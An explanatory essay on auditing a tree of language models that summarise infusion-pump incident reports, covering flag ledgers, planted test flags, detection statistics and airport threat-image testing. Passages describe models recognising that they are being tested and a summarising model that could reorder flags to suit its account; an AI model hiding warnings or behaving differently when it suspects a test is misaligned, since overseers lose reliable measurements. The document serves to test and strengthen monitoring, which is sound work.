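| Flag L87-1: "Alarm stayed silent while the line was blocked." | |
|---|---|
| Reason for closing | "Blocked the line 20 times on the same model. The alarm sounded every time." |
| Objection | "The report says the battery was low. The tests used a full one." |
| Second decision | "Closed. The alarm has its own power supply; see circuit diagram, page 4." |

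The two sides should get similar space, and the objection should appear in full. A reader who sees only "closed after review" can't tell that the tests missed the condition in the report.

*The remaining closures* need only a table of counts by ground:

| Ground for closing | Flags | High-severity flags among them |
|---|---|---|
| The flag misreads the report | 21 | 2 |
| An ordinary cause explains the event | 38 | 4 |
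| A test did not reproduce the problem | 9 | 1 |
| An existing safeguard prevents harm | 4 | 0 |
| The company has fixed the defect | 3 | 0 |

The reader can use the counts to decide which closures to check. If one ground suddenly accounts for 70 of 75 closures, someone may be using it as a stock reason. Four high-severity flags closed as "ordinary cause" are also worth opening.

Every number in the table links to the flags it counts, and every flag links to its full record and the source passage. Printed copies need flag identifiers and paragraph numbers instead of links. At three minutes for each open flag, five for each dispute and two for the counts, the reader needs 40 minutes rather than more than four hours.

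### Does a limit on displayed flags break the rule?

Forty minutes is possible only because just six flags are open. If 60 were open, a designer might want to display only ten. This does not break the no-silent-drop rule as long as the complete ledger comes with the report and the page includes a note on what was left out, such as "10 of 60 open flags shown, 50 more in the ledger, none of them high-severity".

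When someone pastes the page into a presentation or forwards it as a picture, the next reader gets ten flags without the ledger, and the limit becomes a silent drop. The line with the totals should be part of the list itself, so that any copy of the list includes it. If the recipient can't have access to the ledger, the list should have no limit.

A limit can also hide a growing backlog. Suppose engineers decide on ten flags a week while fifteen new ones arrive. The page always shows ten, but after 20 weeks another 100 are waiting. If the software always displays the most severe flags first, some of the others may never appear. The page should give the age of the oldest flag not shown, and perhaps two of the ten places should go to the flags that have waited longest. High-severity flags should always appear, however many there are.

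### Burying a flag by order or wording

A reader can miss a flag that is ranked low in the list. Suppose the software scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 3 and ranks flags by the product. The latch flag has high severity and low likelihood, so it scores 3. A flag about a flickering display, with medium severity and high likelihood, scores 6 and ranks above it. Ranking by the number of reports is worse, because it puts every lone warning at the bottom. The default order should be by severity, then by how long the flag has been open. Software should apply this order so that the model writing the root's summary can't rearrange the list to fit its account.

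Wording can have the same effect without changing a fact. The 2002 estimate said "most agencies" believed that Iraq's efforts to obtain the tubes and other equipment were compelling evidence of a uranium enrichment programme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explains that the phrase referred to four agencies, two of which collect intelligence but don't analyse it from all sources. The four agencies that do analyse intelligence from all sources were evenly split on the tubes. A reader who saw "two of the four agencies that analyse all the evidence, including the nuclear experts, disagree" would have formed a very different impression.

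In the pump report, the sentence "255 of 256 leaves found no problem with the latch" would be accurate but misleading, because those 255 leaves never read report 2,951. The final report should therefore state who examined the evidence for a flag and what they concluded. It should never weigh a flag by the number of nodes that did not raise it.

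## Testing the system with planted flags

The checker tests only whether flags are carried up the tree. Recognizing a defect that a leaf missed or a flag that an engineer wrongly closed requires already knowing the right answer, so testers can create cases where the answer is known. A planted flag is a test warning with a known correct outcome that testers put into the tree to see whether it survives and what people or models decide about it.

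### Four tests

| Question | What the testers plant | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the leaves raise flags? | A defect written into an ordinary report | The leaf flags it in the right severity tier |
| Do flags reach the root? | A finished flag record in a leaf's ledger | The root receives it with its words and history intact |
| Do different problems survive merging? | Two flags in nearly the same words, with one real difference | Both stay open and nobody links them as one defect |
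| Do deciders get it right? | A flag whose cause engineers already know | The decider confirms a real defect and closes a false alarm |

Each test except the one for carrying also needs harmless cases, because without them a system can get a perfect score by doing something useless. A leaf that flags all 16 of its reports will catch every planted defect. A merging step that never links anything keeps every pair apart, and a decider who confirms every flag never dismisses a real defect.

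To test the leaves, take a real report about a flat battery and add the sentence "After the battery change, a two-hour infusion finished in 70 minutes." In a harmless version of the same report, the infusion finishes on time. A leaf that flags both versions isn't reacting to the wrong dose. Fifty planted defects, each in a different leaf, would affect about 1.2% of the 4,096 reports.

Awkward records, such as very long ones or ones with unusual characters, are the best test of whether nodes carry flags upward. Testers should also deliberately make the software drop a planted flag at middle node 12. If the checker accepts that node's output, the checker is broken.

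To test merging, testers can copy the flag for report 2,951 and change only "Door would not close" to "Alarm did not sound". They should also add true matches that are worded differently, like reports 212 and 2,907, which the system should link.

Deciders can work on old flags whose cause later tests have established, using the evidence available at the time. About half the flags should point to real defects, because a decider who closed every flag would score well on the pump example's natural mix.

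The tests of raising, carrying and merging can run on a copy of the tree, so that no invented defect enters the real report. The answers stay outside the tree, where no node can read them. Planted flags should appear in the engineers' ordinary queue, since engineers may take more care if they know they are being tested. The software reveals that a flag was a test as soon as an engineer decides on it, before anyone recalls a pump. It also removes the flag from all counts and merge links.

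### How many test cases are enough

Suppose testers plant 300 records and all 300 reach the root. If the tree loses each record with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, that is 4.9%. A loss rate of 1% or more would therefore produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. When no records are lost, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number planted.

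| Planted records, all of which survive | Loss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the tree loses even one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation does not hold if losses cluster at one faulty node. If testers scatter 300 records at random over the 256 leaves, about 79 leaves will receive none, and the test would miss a fault in one of those. It is better to give each leaf one record and then distribute the other 44.

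Measuring the success rate of a step that sometimes fails takes many cases. If the leaves flag 45 of 50 planted defects, the score is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. Narrowing this range to about three points either way takes nearly 400 cases.

### From the source document to a decision

A real defect leads to action only if every step succeeds. Suppose testing gives the success rates below. The last one comes from planting an open flag in a draft of the final report and checking whether the head of safety acts on it.

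| Step | Success rate | Overall rate if this step became perfect |
|---|---|---|
| A leaf raises the flag | 90% | 83% |
| The software carries it to the root | 100% | 75% |
| It survives merging as a separate problem | 97% | 77% |
| The decider confirms it | 90% | 83% |
| The final reader acts on it | 95% | 79% |

The overall rate is 0.90 × 1 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 75%. About one in four real defects leads to no action, even though the system never drops a flag. If the three pump defects succeed or fail independently, the chance that the company acts on all three is 42%.

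Carrying needs no further work, and perfect merging would add only two points. Perfect raising or perfect deciding would each add about eight, so the choice between them depends on cost. If a second model reread all the reports and independently caught 90% of defects, the overall rate would rise to 82%. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it would also add about 80 false flags, which would take an engineer 27 hours to check. A second decider who caught 90% of the wrong closures would bring the same gain. Checking the 12 high-severity flags takes about four hours, so the company should start there, provided the leaves rate serious defects correctly.

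If the leaves catch only 83% of defects, as assumed earlier, the overall rate falls to 69%. Having the leaves raise a flag for every defect would then add 14 points, the largest gain available from improving any one step.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that the steps fail independently, but a vague report may be hard for both a leaf and an engineer to interpret. Testers should therefore follow some planted defects through every step and compare the overall rate with the product of the separate rates. Outsiders rarely see an overall rate. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag test transcripts of harmful behaviour, but not how many of those transcripts reach human review.

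### Planted threats in airport baggage

Many airports test their security screeners with a technique called threat image projection. As screeners examine X-ray images of bags, the software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to some of them, typically 1–4%. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. In the EU, screeners who score below a set threshold must take extra training.

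The technique also addresses a known weakness of human attention, which is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planted targets make threats seem less rare. In one experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Adding test images, with feedback after each, raised the detection rate for the other rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%.

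Planted flags might keep engineers alert in the same way. Adding nine real defects from old records would take three hours and raise the share of real flags from 3.5% to 13%. A defect planted in one batch can't make a leaf model more alert in another, because the model starts afresh on each batch, so for the leaves the tests only measure performance.

In the main field study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of success on the covert tests.

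However, screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, which was below their average score on planted images. The planted-image score is useful for comparing screeners, but it overstates how many real threats they would find. The researchers also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image. An engineer could make the same mistake by treating every strange flag as a probable test.

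Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Fortune (2015) reported that undercover teams in the United States got weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 trials. Those teams were trying to beat the whole checkpoint, and X-ray images were only one part of it. The pump maker likewise needs some testers who try to get a defect past the whole tree by any route they can find.

### Test cases that are too easy to recognize

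About one planted baggage image in six looks artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to the items around it. To measure the effect, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 planted images. They estimated that without the badly aligned items, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags had a much larger effect, lowering detection by about 10 percentage points, and a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag.

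A planted pump defect can also be too easy to catch if it appears in a short, clear report about nothing else. Real reports may mention the wrong dose halfway through a complaint about a late delivery, so testers should hide some defects in long, muddled reports.

Another problem is that language models can often recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The paper also cites a retrieval task in which Claude 3 Opus suspected that someone had inserted text "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". A defect planted among thousands of dull reports could look just as suspicious.

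A leaf that recognizes a test might search more carefully than usual, which would inflate its score, or it might ignore the defect as fictional. How often either happens is uncertain. Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, which probably reveals more awareness than they would show unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that models that say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. But it also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognized the test.

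Models are less likely to recognise a test as a test when it is built from real material. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took real conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of traditional, mostly synthetic tests. But the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replaying the pump reports has a similar limit, because they contain only three defects. Small edits to real reports provide more defects while keeping most of the original text.

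Testers can check their edits by giving a model an even mix of untouched reports and reports with harmless edits, then asking which were edited. If the model is right much more than half the time, the editing leaves traces. Testers should not use reports with planted defects for this check, because the model could identify those by looking for the defect.

### Nodes tuned to the tests

If a designer keeps adjusting the leaves' prompt until the leaves catch every planted defect, the leaves may improve only on the test. Becker and colleagues found a similar effect in people searching for two target letters. When every test image contained the same target letter, people got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that this happened because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in tests.

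If all the planted pump defects involve fast delivery, the designer could easily build leaves that miss a silent alarm. Testers should keep some kinds of defect secret from the designer and report those results separately. If the leaves catch 95% of the familiar kinds and 78% of the secret ones, 78% is the better estimate of how often they will catch a defect nobody has thought of. Once the designer has seen a secret case, the testers have to replace it.

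Old test cases become less informative even without deliberate tuning. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or came to know the images. With most scores near the top, distinguishing good screeners from weaker ones took 189 images per screener, compared with 93 at the start for the same reliability. The researchers recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

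### What an outside judge should ask for

A regulator or a hospital that buys the pumps can't judge the tree from one overall score. It should ask for these figures, each with the number of cases behind it:

| Figure | What the company could otherwise hide |
|---|---|
| Share of real documents that the tree read | Defects in documents that no leaf received |
| Planted defects raised, by type and severity, with the false-alarm rate from the same run | A type that the leaves always miss, or leaves that flag everything |
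| Planted records lost, and the number of nodes tested | A fault at a node that no test record passed through |
| Different problems wrongly linked, and true matches missed | A merging step that links everything or nothing |
| Wrong closures and wrong confirmations, counted separately | Deciders who close almost every flag |
| Planted defects that led to action, and how long this took | Losses and delays after the leaves raise a flag |
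| Results for kinds of defect kept secret from the designer | Prompts tuned to the test |
| How often a model can tell edited reports from untouched ones | Test cases that give themselves away |

GovAI recommends that AI companies publish some similar figures, including the share of model outputs they monitor and the delay between an attack and its detection.

The judge should also ask who ran the tests and whether any results are missing. The US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2016) found that American airports had not sent complete threat image projection results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. In a later review of covert tests, GAO found that one of the two Transportation Security Administration offices responsible for them could not ensure the quality of its results.

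The best safeguard is for the judge to bring its own test cases, which the company has never seen. The judge doesn't need many to expose a serious weakness. If the leaves flag all 59 planted defects, the judge can be 95% confident that the leaves miss fewer than 5% of defects like those.
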